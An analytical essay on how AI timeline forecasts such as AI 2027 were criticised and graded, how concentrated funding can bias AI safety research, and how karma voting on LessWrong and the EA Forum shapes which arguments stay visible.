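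Lifland asked the critic which parts of the publicity had been misleading, and conceded that the appendix did not state prominently how much it relied on choices of this kind. He was reluctant to add a warning because he thought the forecast was informative and people outside the rationalist community might dismiss it as useless. He also suspected that he was making excuses for his earlier decision. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland's fear was understandable, but the experiments on uncertain advice suggest that the disclaimer would have reduced trust in the forecast less than he expected. Without it, readers could not fairly judge how much weight to give the forecast.

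Zvi accepted many of titotal's technical points, including that nearly all the parameters needed wider ranges, that the backward calculation exposed a fault, and that much of the detailed model was guesswork. He would have used something closer to the simple model, and his own median was substantially later than 2027. But he thought titotal was judging a forecast about human affairs by the standards of physics. People have to decide what to study, fund or regulate whether or not a good model exists, and he thought an explicit estimate would serve them better than an unstated one.

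He also observed that wider ranges allow for faster progress as well as slower. A reader replied that the two sides aren't symmetrical, because a forecast for 2027 made in 2025 can be at most two years too late but can be decades too early.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. A writer who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticism but doubted that such plans exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise could be poor preparation for both. The writer added that most people were doing nothing about AI, which is also a bet, and that the decisions people reported making because of short timelines, such as saving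 less for a few years, were mostly reversible.

Commenters on titotal's post argued that an explicit model can be worse than none. One cited an economics paper whose figures made a weak case for austerity look settled. Politicians across Europe used the paper to justify austerity, but it became much less convincing after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error. Another commenter proposed using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027 little weight among them.

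How good the model needs to be depends on the decision it is used for. A ministry considering a contingency plan for very capable AI needs to know only that 2027 isn't an absurd date for it, and even a rough model can help establish that. A student who will leave university only if AGI is likely before she graduates needs a good estimate of the probability, but the model's dates moved by more than a year when its authors corrected it. One commenter also worried that governments would treat short timelines as a reason to race China, an irreversible choice.

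### One standard for authors and critics

titotal's title called the timeline model "bad". Zvi objected that this lowered the project's status among people who would read only the title, while the text beneath it was an excellent critique. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda defended the word. He said titotal had already discussed the details with the authors, and was now telling a wider public that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige. A title was an efficient way to do so.

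Another commenter thought the complaint was one-sided, and that people who objected to an unflattering adjective should also object to a gripping story about the end of the world, since storytelling works equally well for true and false claims. A defender of AI 2027 replied that its authors had discussed technical disagreements over early drafts at length before promoting it, and that titotal's post was much worse in its use of rhetorical tricks. The commenter answered that titotal had also consulted the authors before publishing.

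Both sides had checked their work with others, and both made mistakes that they later corrected. titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood after finding that the forecasters' RE-Bench dates appeared in one of the appendix's tables. Both also chose titles that implied more to casual readers than the text supported. "AI 2027" suggested a date that most of the forecasters thought too early, and the word "bad" in the critique's title suggested that it had ruled out 2027, which it hadn't. The scenario's title did more harm because far more people saw it.

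The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Zvi answered, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He had a point, since a stranger had checked the code line by line. But most people who read AI 2027 did so before titotal's critique appeared.

### How the predictions turned out

In February 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

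| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June | Reached by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65 per cent depended on how the team combined the results. Taken individually, the predictions had a mean score of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team preferred to average by category because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, a reasonable choice that lowered the grade. One of the lowest marks was for how much AI was speeding up research, partly because the team had since decided that it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that this revision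 arguably made the grading too harsh.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents predicted a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the result was 81. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

Time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the authors' faulty graph showed. The graph had made their model look less accurate than it was.

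Their dates moved later at first. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. They published new estimates in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported that their dates had become slightly earlier since then. They now put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, and if it continued at 75 per cent, coding would be fully automated in about mid-2027. This grade isn't directly comparable with February's, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which they had done badly. They also reported that China had not merged its AI companies' efforts as the story predicted, and that the leading American companies had weaker security than predicted.

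By August they trusted time horizons less. They weren't sure what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to measure *uplift*, which is how many times faster a company's engineers can write code with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 at the time and thought that coding would be fully automated at about 20. He estimated that the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028. If uplift was only 1.04 at the time, which he treated as roughly the lowest possible value, full automation would take 44 months.

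Uplift is easier than a time horizon to relate to automation, but it is harder to measure. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who estimated an average uplift of 4, while METR had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study. He thought the employees probably exaggerated, and METR thought its own figures were too low.

### A good forecast from a doubtful model

The story has held up fairly well for one so detailed, although its most dramatic events are not yet due. This doesn't show that the accelerating curve is right, because no measurement of AI systems in 2025 was exact enough to distinguish it from a constant doubling time. After nine months, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes would be 60 minutes with a constant doubling time and 65 minutes if each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. By March 2027 the two horizons would be about 10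 and 38 hours, so the difference should become visible, though horizons will also be harder to measure by then.

Lifland's judgement also seems to have done better than his model. The detailed model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had put it in 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he wrote that the later date now looked more accurate. Some mistakes did turn up, and the largest corrections all made the dates later.

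But the authors' modelling influenced their judgement. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2035 to 2032 because of early versions of the model, while Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of the detailed model's argument. These changes narrowed the gap between their medians from about eight years to about four, though neither adopted the model's output as his own forecast.

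### Letting readers tell story, model and judgement apart

The appendix already did some of this well. It printed the models' dates and the forecasters' overall judgements in separate rows, next to those of outsiders who disagreed. AI 2027 published its code, without which titotal could not have discovered that the RE-Bench curve was missing from it. Most later edits are dated, and the old figures remain, so readers can see what changed.

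The parts of AI 2027 that readers saw first needed the same care. The project could have stated under its title that 2027 was one of the most likely years for AGI and that the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2031. It could also have labeled each chart as measurements, the output of a named model run or an illustration. If the chart of time horizons had been marked as an illustration, nobody could fairly have used it to test the forecast against new AI systems.

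Readers also need to know which inputs were measured and which the forecasters chose, and how much the forecast changes when a chosen input changes. For AI 2027, readers would have learned more from a single sentence about the 10 per cent than from several of the charts. It helps if forecasters fix their inputs before they see the result. In August 2026 the authors said they had tried to do this, but disclosed that Lifland had looked at the output of one simplified model first. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, had given him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he had chosen the inputs for all three.

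The grading would be more convincing if the authors settled in advance which predictions would count and how much, or let someone else decide. They would also have to state the forecast's conditions from the start. They did not make clear until August 2026 that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that they were allowing for political delays, while some of the authors were assuming there would be none. If governments or companies now deliberately slow AI development and the predicted AI arrives late, that will not show that the new dates were wrong.

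## Funding research without rewarding agreement

Readers can correct for a forecaster's choice of inputs if they know what was chosen, but correcting for research that nobody funded is harder because they never see it. Grants can distort what a field appears to believe, either because applicants adjust what they say to please a funder or because the funder selects people who already agree with it.

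### Adjustment and selection

Suppose 100 researchers study AI risk. Half put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and half at 20 per cent, so their average estimate is 11 per cent. A funder supports 5 of the less worried researchers and 20 of the more worried ones. The average estimate among these 25 is 16.4 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or said anything untrue.

Adjustment could produce the same figure. If the funder supported everyone, but 30 of the 50 less worried researchers wrote "20 per cent" in their applications to be safe, the average stated estimate would also be 16.4. The funder could tell the two cases apart with an anonymous survey. If applicants had adjusted their answers, they would now give their real estimates, and the average would fall to 11. The average would stay at 16.4 if the funder had selected people who already held those views, since they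 would repeat their earlier answers. Encouraging applicants to be candid therefore does not correct for selection.

The effect of selection also grows over time if funded researchers train their successors. Of the 25 people with grants, 80 per cent hold the higher estimate. If they train 100 newcomers who adopt their views, and the funder supports each camp at the same rates as before, the average estimate in the next funded group will be 18.9 per cent.

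A funder may have good reasons to choose this way. People who take a danger seriously are more willing to spend years on it, and their projects may be more useful to someone who wants to prevent it. But journalists and officials make a mistake when they treat the average opinion of funded researchers as the opinion of everyone who has studied the question. In the example, a reader who knew the funding rates could correct for this by counting each less worried grantee as 10 people and each more worried one as 2.5, which gives 11 per cent again. In practice, she would need to know the views of people the funder turned down and people who never applied.

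### How drug companies shaped a consensus

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) showed how selection can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Its example is a class of drugs that doctors prescribed to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks.

Cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard checked whether patients stayed alive, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured how far the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies paid for the quicker studies. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began to test more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept using his method and kept his funding, and the companies arranged for him to chair a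 conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs.

In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had used the same methods before the companies paid him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial. Holman and Bruner concluded that three conditions were enough to bias the field: researchers started with different methods, careers depended on output, and companies could choose whom to support.

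They tested this with a computer simulation of 20 researchers. Withholding the drug succeeds 50 per cent of the time and giving it succeeds 45 per cent of the time, but the researchers don't know this. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Researchers define success differently, so one person's method may make the drug appear to work 49 per cent of the time and another's 41 per cent. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement starts with random beliefs and learns the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.

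A company then funds every researcher whose method makes the drug look more than 3 percentage points better than it is. The money buys extra trials and changes nothing else about the recipient. A researcher who goes from 75 trials a round to 175 supplies more of the evidence her colleagues see. She is also 2.3 times as likely to train a newcomer as a colleague who still runs 75.

Company money made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and the effect grew with the amount. If everyone used the same method, the money had no effect because the company had no methods to choose between. Varied methods did some harm even without the company, since some of them happened to favour the drug.

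An independent funder made matters worse if it rewarded researchers for productivity alone. Suppose it supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who runs 60 of her own and 20 for the company qualifies, while a colleague who runs 70 without company money doesn't. The independent funder improved the community's accuracy only when it didn't count trials the company had paid for.

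The company in this model knows from the start how each researcher's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real sponsor knows this, and suspected that this assumption produced the model's result. In their simulation of 100 scientists, the company has to learn by trial and error whose work suits it, and it learns nothing about anyone it doesn't fund. To their surprise, the company still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied widely it could push the scientists to the wrong conclusion.

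Empirical studies of medical research are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews in which company-sponsored research favoured the sponsor more often than independent research did, although it did at least as well on the usual quality checks. Selection would explain that, but so would companies' habit of leaving unwelcome results unpublished.

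The simulated company influences research just by preferring some methods to others, without deceiving or pressuring anyone. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe can do the same by favoring theoretical arguments about AI over historical trends, or the reverse, even though the donor, unlike a company selling a drug, loses by being misled. If the donor's preference is right, this process makes the field more accurate. A trial that counted deaths eventually tested the heart drugs, but no such test of estimates of extinction by 2100 will come in time to correct a donor who backed the wrong method.

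### One large funder

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one organisation. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, gives these figures for the five largest funders it covers.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
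| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) gave a little over 70 per cent of the total from funders in the digest. Its share will fall to about 56 per cent in 2026 if all the funders spend the amounts projected in the digest. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another. The numbers also leave out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants and what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

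Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It usually looks for grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications. This can find people who would never have applied, but researchers outside its staff's networks may never be considered.

Concentration of funding matters most when a grantee couldn't replace its main funder. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) proposed testing whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left. He thinks nobody could for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. Lewars advises wealthy donors for a living and runs a small fund, an interest he declares.

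The funders arriving in 2026 would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on the industry it studies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Lewars expects tens of billions of dollars from people who grew rich at AI companies. Public money isn't entirely separate from the industry either. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business among the backers of a British government programme. The programme's budget is about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

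### Good Ventures withdraws

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of fields, which together received less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. It said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the work. Its leaders had taken on so many causes that they were "stretched too thin", and they wanted to concentrate on those they felt more committed to. It admitted that it was probably passing up important opportunities and hoped other donors would take some of them.

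The announcement didn't list the fields, but a reader named several in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Another was digital minds, or research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics there. habryka, the head of LessWrong, guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna were avoiding work that might hurt their reputation or was "weird" in ways that caused other problems. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, but that the problems affected the whole movement. Research on digital minds, for example, encourages people to think that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He later withdrew his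 agreement, saying readers had misunderstood it. He had meant to agree about the other problems, not to say that reputation was the main reason.

His other answers partly support that reading. He said he had long funded insect welfare without being convinced it was a better use of money than helping chickens or pigs, and that defending work he doubted took energy he needed elsewhere. He also said that political work he did believe in made him anxious about retribution. But when a commenter pointed out that most of the bad press concerned fields he was still funding, he said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. Reputation was evidently one consideration, but outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered.

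Moskovitz had also come to dislike some of the movement's habits. In a comment that Young reproduced, he complained that welcoming people with fringe opinions, provided they held one true and unpopular view, had become "a kind of purity test".

Moskovitz said he thought all the work Good Ventures stopped funding was valuable in expectation, so the decision isn't a clear case of rewarding agreement. But it shows that a topic can lose its main funder for reasons unrelated to its merits. If research on digital minds declines afterwards, that won't be evidence that researchers found the question unimportant.

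### Allegations about applicants

The claim that grantees shape their work to please funders rests mostly on insiders' recollections. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, was giving away very large sums. A LessWrong commenter recalled that many people rushed to start projects on doubtful premises because they expected the fund to like them. The commenter thought the same was still happening around Open Philanthropy, producing a lot of bad research and leading people to enforce pointless norms in the hope of grants. The commenter believed that most of this happened in good faith. A funder sets a sensible standard, applicants learn to meet it without serving its purpose, and the funder is misled even though hardly anyone intended that.

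The comment named no projects, so nobody can check how many there were or whether they would have started anyway. A fund that offers a lot of money for a neglected problem ought to attract new projects, and some of them will be poor. Lewars gives a more specific example. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?", though a sensible charity might ask this about any major donor without changing its conclusions.

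habryka has made the strongest accusations against Open Philanthropy. In a podcast introduced by TimothyTelleenLawton (2025), in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely restricted the organisation. In the forum discussion he also said that its staff had discouraged him for years from building grant programmes that would have brought in other donors. He has a grievance, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding everything his organisation did apart from LessWrong. He also sees things that outsiders don't, for the same reason.

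Moskovitz disputed some of this, saying that Open Philanthropy's employees didn't share a single opinion, that many of them disagreed with him, and that as far as he knew nobody had lost their job over the matter. But he accepted that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he said he hadn't intended and would try to reduce. He was relying on habryka's account of how people felt, so this concession doesn't independently confirm it. He also regretted that the movement had come to depend on one funder, and took much of the responsibility for that.

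Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of either mechanism for AI safety. To detect adjustment, researchers would have to compare what applicants write to a funder with what they say anonymously. To detect selection, a funder would have to record every applicant's estimate of the risk before deciding, then publish the average estimates of those it accepted and those it rejected. Neither study would be expensive.

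### Showing the reasoning

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published guidance on "reasoning transparency". He advised researchers to open with their main conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. This helps a grantmaker recognise careful work even when she rejects its conclusion. It also makes it harder for applicants to borrow the funder's estimate, because they have to invent reasons for it.

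Transparency doesn't change who is selected. If five sceptics and 20 worriers are all candid, their estimates still average 16.4 per cent. Asking for transparency can also become a test of style. When the Future Fund invited criticism of its views on AI, it told entrants that it liked explicit probabilities and arguments laid out premise by premise, and that it would find technical experts more persuasive if they seemed comfortable with subjective probabilities. These preferences are reasonable, and the fund didn't make them requirements. But a funder who holds them may mistake an excellent engineer who never puts a number on a hunch for a weak thinker, and will then be selecting by method, as the drug companies did.

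### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund published its estimates about AI and offered large prizes to anyone who could persuade it to change them. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition and supplied the estimates, wrote that the fund's judgements had received too little outside scrutiny and that "all of this AI stuff" might be a misguided sideshow.

| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
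|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Unlike ordinary grants, which give applicants a reason to agree with the funder, these prizes gave them a reason to disagree. They also slightly favoured arguments that the risk was lower, because moving an estimate from 15 per cent down to 3 per cent takes a weaker argument than moving it up to 75 per cent. The move down divides the odds by 5.7, from 3 to 17 to 3 to 97, while the move up multiplies them by 17, to 3 to 1.

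The fund still judged whether an entry had persuaded it, and it didn't promise to read every entry. It planned to rely partly on people it trusted to point out the good ones, so outsiders still needed insiders to notice their work. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit it was a mistake. The fund therefore asked the company Good Judgment to pick a panel of superforecasters, who could recommend their own prizes for entries the fund had wrongly passed over.

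FTX went bankrupt before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. The competition therefore never showed whether a funder would pay $1.5 million to learn that it was wrong. Some of the work survived, including Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which is listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page.

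Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, partly to encourage people who had already begun work for the Future Fund to publish it. It divided $225,000 among six winners. According to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, there were 135 submissions, so the prize money came to about $1,700 per entry.

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, for arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in AGI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing a common argument that human evolution gives reason to expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the chance that an AI system would become deceptive by default at under 1 per cent, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who used comparable past events to estimate the risk of an AI takeover.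 The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, for arguing that AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential risk, and Alex Bates, for a paper on uncertainty in AI forecasts.

Most of the winners were thus less worried than the funder. Open Philanthropy rewarded disagreement, but when asked on the forum, the organiser said the entries hadn't moved the judges' views very much. He said sceptical winners were to be expected because the contest had asked for the best challenges to those views. He also warned against treating Open Philanthropy as having one opinion. Before the contest, the judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, had ranged from about 5 to about 50 per cent.

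Both answers are fair, since an argument can be good without being convincing. But readers had asked which entries changed whose estimates, and the announcement of the winners doesn't report any judge's estimates from before and after. Publishing them would have been easy and would have tested whether the entries changed the judges' minds. One reader had the opposite complaint, that the list of winners made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI just when the danger was becoming urgent. A funder that pays for dissent can expect people to assume it agrees with the work it rewards. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who criticise the field from outside, count prize competitions among the activities that sustain its own culture of reasoning.

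### Paying for critics

Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament, calling the report the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was far below the AI experts', so Open Philanthropy was rewarding unwelcome news. Schukraft notes that Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament itself, and the institute had done the work before it could count on the money.

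The relationship has since become closer. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's research. It also paid for the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped find the worried participants. This funding doesn't mean the institute has softened its findings, and it published the sceptics' very low estimates from that project. But a critic who depends on one donor has the same reasons to be careful as any other grantee. A donor can weaken those reasons by promising several years of money in advance, letting someone else choose the critics, and giving up any say over what they publish.

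The two payments for criticism in 2023 came to $300,000, less than a thousandth of what the organisation gave to AI safety in 2025. Total spending on criticism is larger if grants such as those to the institute are included. Even so, a young researcher choosing a career will notice that it is much easier to earn a living by working on AI risk than by doubting it.

### Several funders

When there are several funders, a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. Suppose a sound but unorthodox project has a 20 per cent chance of being accepted by any given funder. Its chance of going unfunded is 80 per cent with one funder, but about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) with five who judge independently.

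By the same arithmetic, having more funders makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of five funders independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly supporting a dangerous experiment, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent. Lewars considers this a serious problem, especially for AI safety. He favours a handful of large professional funders who compare notes, and points out that a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake.

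Funders can prevent disasters by discussing projects with each other, but if they defer to one another's doubts, they will also reject the same unorthodox projects, and five funders will act as one. It would help if they shared information about possible harm but kept their opinions about merit private until each had decided.

Counting funders also overstates how independent they are. Lightcone Commons, which habryka announced in 2026, got its initial money from Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and others who already gave to AI safety. Lewars concedes that new foundations may also hire from the same small circle. If they judge applicants by their publications, they will favour people whom the dominant funder made productive, as Holman and Bruner's independent agency did. To avoid this, they would have to discount work that the dominant funder paid for, which seems unfair to the people who did it and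 requires accurate disclosure of funding sources.

Open Philanthropy has moved towards working with other donors. Its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes this as a major change of direction, made as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. The money may come from more sources without reflecting a wider range of judgement, since the same staff would still advise on where it goes.

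### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. If all 100 researchers in the earlier example pass the review, the winners' expected average estimate is 11 per cent. If the reviewers pass all of the worried researchers but only half of the others, it rises to 14 per cent. The lottery removes bias from the final choice but keeps whatever bias the reviewers introduced. Some funders also let the highest-rated proposals skip the draw, which gives the reviewers' preferences more weight.

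Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto added a funder that chose at random to their simulation. The company could then mislead the scientists only if the scientists' methods varied more widely than before, but some runs still never reached full agreement on the truth. The random funder didn't screen anyone, so the result is weak evidence about lotteries with a review stage. They recommended exploring random funding, but wanted further simulations of its drawbacks before anyone committed to it.

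Lotteries have a further drawback in AI safety, because some projects could be dangerous and reviewers would have to keep them out of the draw. A large funder could limit the risk by using a lottery only for small grants to people it would otherwise narrowly reject. Since only chance would separate winners from losers, the funder could also compare their later work and opinions to learn how its money affects people's views, which it couldn't do with a contest.

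## Running a forum where disagreement survives

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum publish more than most members can read, so both sites rely on votes to decide what stays visible. If voters favour familiar conclusions or well-known authors, a good objection can drop out of view before the people who need it see it.

### What the votes are meant to reward

Members of both sites vote posts and comments up or down. The resulting score, called *karma*, affects how prominently a piece appears, and a member's total karma roughly measures their standing. An upvote is supposed to mean that the voter wants to see more contributions like this one. Members can also cast a strong vote, which counts for more if they have more karma. A guide by jimrandomh and others gives LessWrong's scale.

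| Voter's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

The vote weights give more say to people whose past contributions other members valued. One of the system's builders defended them by pointing to other sites, where whoever turns up when a topic becomes popular dominates the voting. A critic in *revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum discussion, replied that the members with the most karma are the most active, and so probably already the most committed to the movement. The critic had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but could cast strong votes worth 5 points.

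A standard result about voting suggests that when voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. By this rule, a veteran who is right 96 per cent of the time deserves 16 times the weight of a newcomer who is right 55 per cent of the time. If the newcomer is right two times in three, the veteran could be wrong only about once in 65,000 votes to deserve the same ratio. Weights as unequal as LessWrong's therefore make sense only if newcomers' votes are only slightly better than chance. Karma also comes from other members' votes, so members who share the community's existing tastes tend to gain more voting weight.

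In 2022 both sites added a second vote on comments, for agreement or disagreement, which affects neither karma nor the order of comments. Readers can use it to reward a well-argued comment while rejecting its conclusion. Some members objected that they would rather see correct comments at the top. Another worried that people would click "disagree" instead of explaining why. The EA Forum's staff also began *curating* posts, returning selected ones to the top of the front page, including good posts that readers missed because of bad timing or a boring title.

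### Whether votes track quality

Members of LessWrong and the EA Forum have occasionally voted again on old posts after time to reflect. In one LessWrong review of 74 posts, the correlation between karma and the later vote was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. An informal comparison of rankings on the EA Forum found a correlation of 0.47, but more than half of the 150 posts that did best in a review of the past decade were missing from the 371 with the most karma. Karma therefore predicted members' later judgement only moderately well. These correlations may even overstate how well it did, because people could only praise posts they had read, and high karma had brought posts more readers.

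The agreement vote hasn't fully separated approval from agreement. *overall karma vs agreement karma*, an informal look at the EA Forum's first months with both votes, found that the two scores were strongly related. One exception was a comment by a member who saw no point in agreement votes. Readers upvoted the comment but voted that they disagreed with it. A commenter noticed that the comments with the most agreement all defended the movement against criticism or questioning, mostly of its leaders.

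The relationship may show that people overrate comments they agree with. It could also arise without bias, because true comments tend to be both useful and easy to agree with, and because widely read comments collect more votes of both kinds. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people who disagree about AI risk to rate how well the same comments are argued.

Studies of other sites give clearer evidence that an author's status affects votes. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, examined Stack Exchange, whose question-and-answer sites display each author's reputation and badges. Authors with better reputations also tend to write better answers, so a simple comparison can't show whether voters respond to the name or the answer. The researchers therefore looked for factors that changed an author's visible reputation but could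 not otherwise affect votes on an answer. They concluded that ordinary regression had understated the effect of a gold badge by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and the effect of an answer's position on the page by a factor of up to 1.9. It had overstated the influence of earlier votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. These estimates depend on the assumption that the chosen factors did not affect votes in any other way, which the researchers could defend but not test.

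For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), researchers gave random votes to new posts and comments on Reddit. In the busiest sections, an early downvote usually left a comment with a significantly lower final score, but an early upvote rarely raised it. If LessWrong works similarly, an early downvote can hurt a comment more than an early upvote can help it. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern tested a similar effect in 2012 by posting mindless positive or negative first comments on LessWrong articles. He found a medium to large effect on karma, but the data fitted his statistical assumptions so badly that he wasn't sure the effect was real.

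Voters also respond to style. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) studied 11 million Reddit posts and found that tentative wording, overcomplicated language and toxicity each reduced the likes and awards a post received. A writer who is honest about her doubts may therefore lose votes. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) compared LessWrong with a Reddit group where people invite others to change their minds and mark the comments that succeed. Personal and anecdotal arguments earned extra upvotes whatever the subject. In the Reddit group, inductive and probabilistic arguments were more likely than average to change someone's mind but did not earn significantly more upvotes. LessWrong's voters were biased against inductive arguments, even though the site prizes reasoning from evidence. But people may upvote an anecdote because it tells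 them something new.

### How a crowd comes to copy its first members

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can end up sharing a mistake by copying one another, a process they called an informational cascade. For example, several readers might be judging whether a new argument is sound. Each studies it privately and reaches the right verdict two times in three. They then announce their verdicts in turn, having heard the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

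The first reader announces her own verdict. If the second reader privately disagrees, he is evenly torn and follows his own judgement, so the two verdicts cancel out and the third reader starts afresh. If he agrees, a third reader who privately disagrees has two verdicts against her own, so she copies them. She would have announced the same verdict whatever she thought, so the fourth reader learns nothing from it. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was, so they copy too.

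A pair of readers are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. After a split, the process starts over. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9), or one time in five, however large it grows. Copying begins after 3.6 readers on average, and has begun by the tenth reader 98 per cent of the time. If 25 readers instead wrote down their private verdicts and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 4 per cent of the time.

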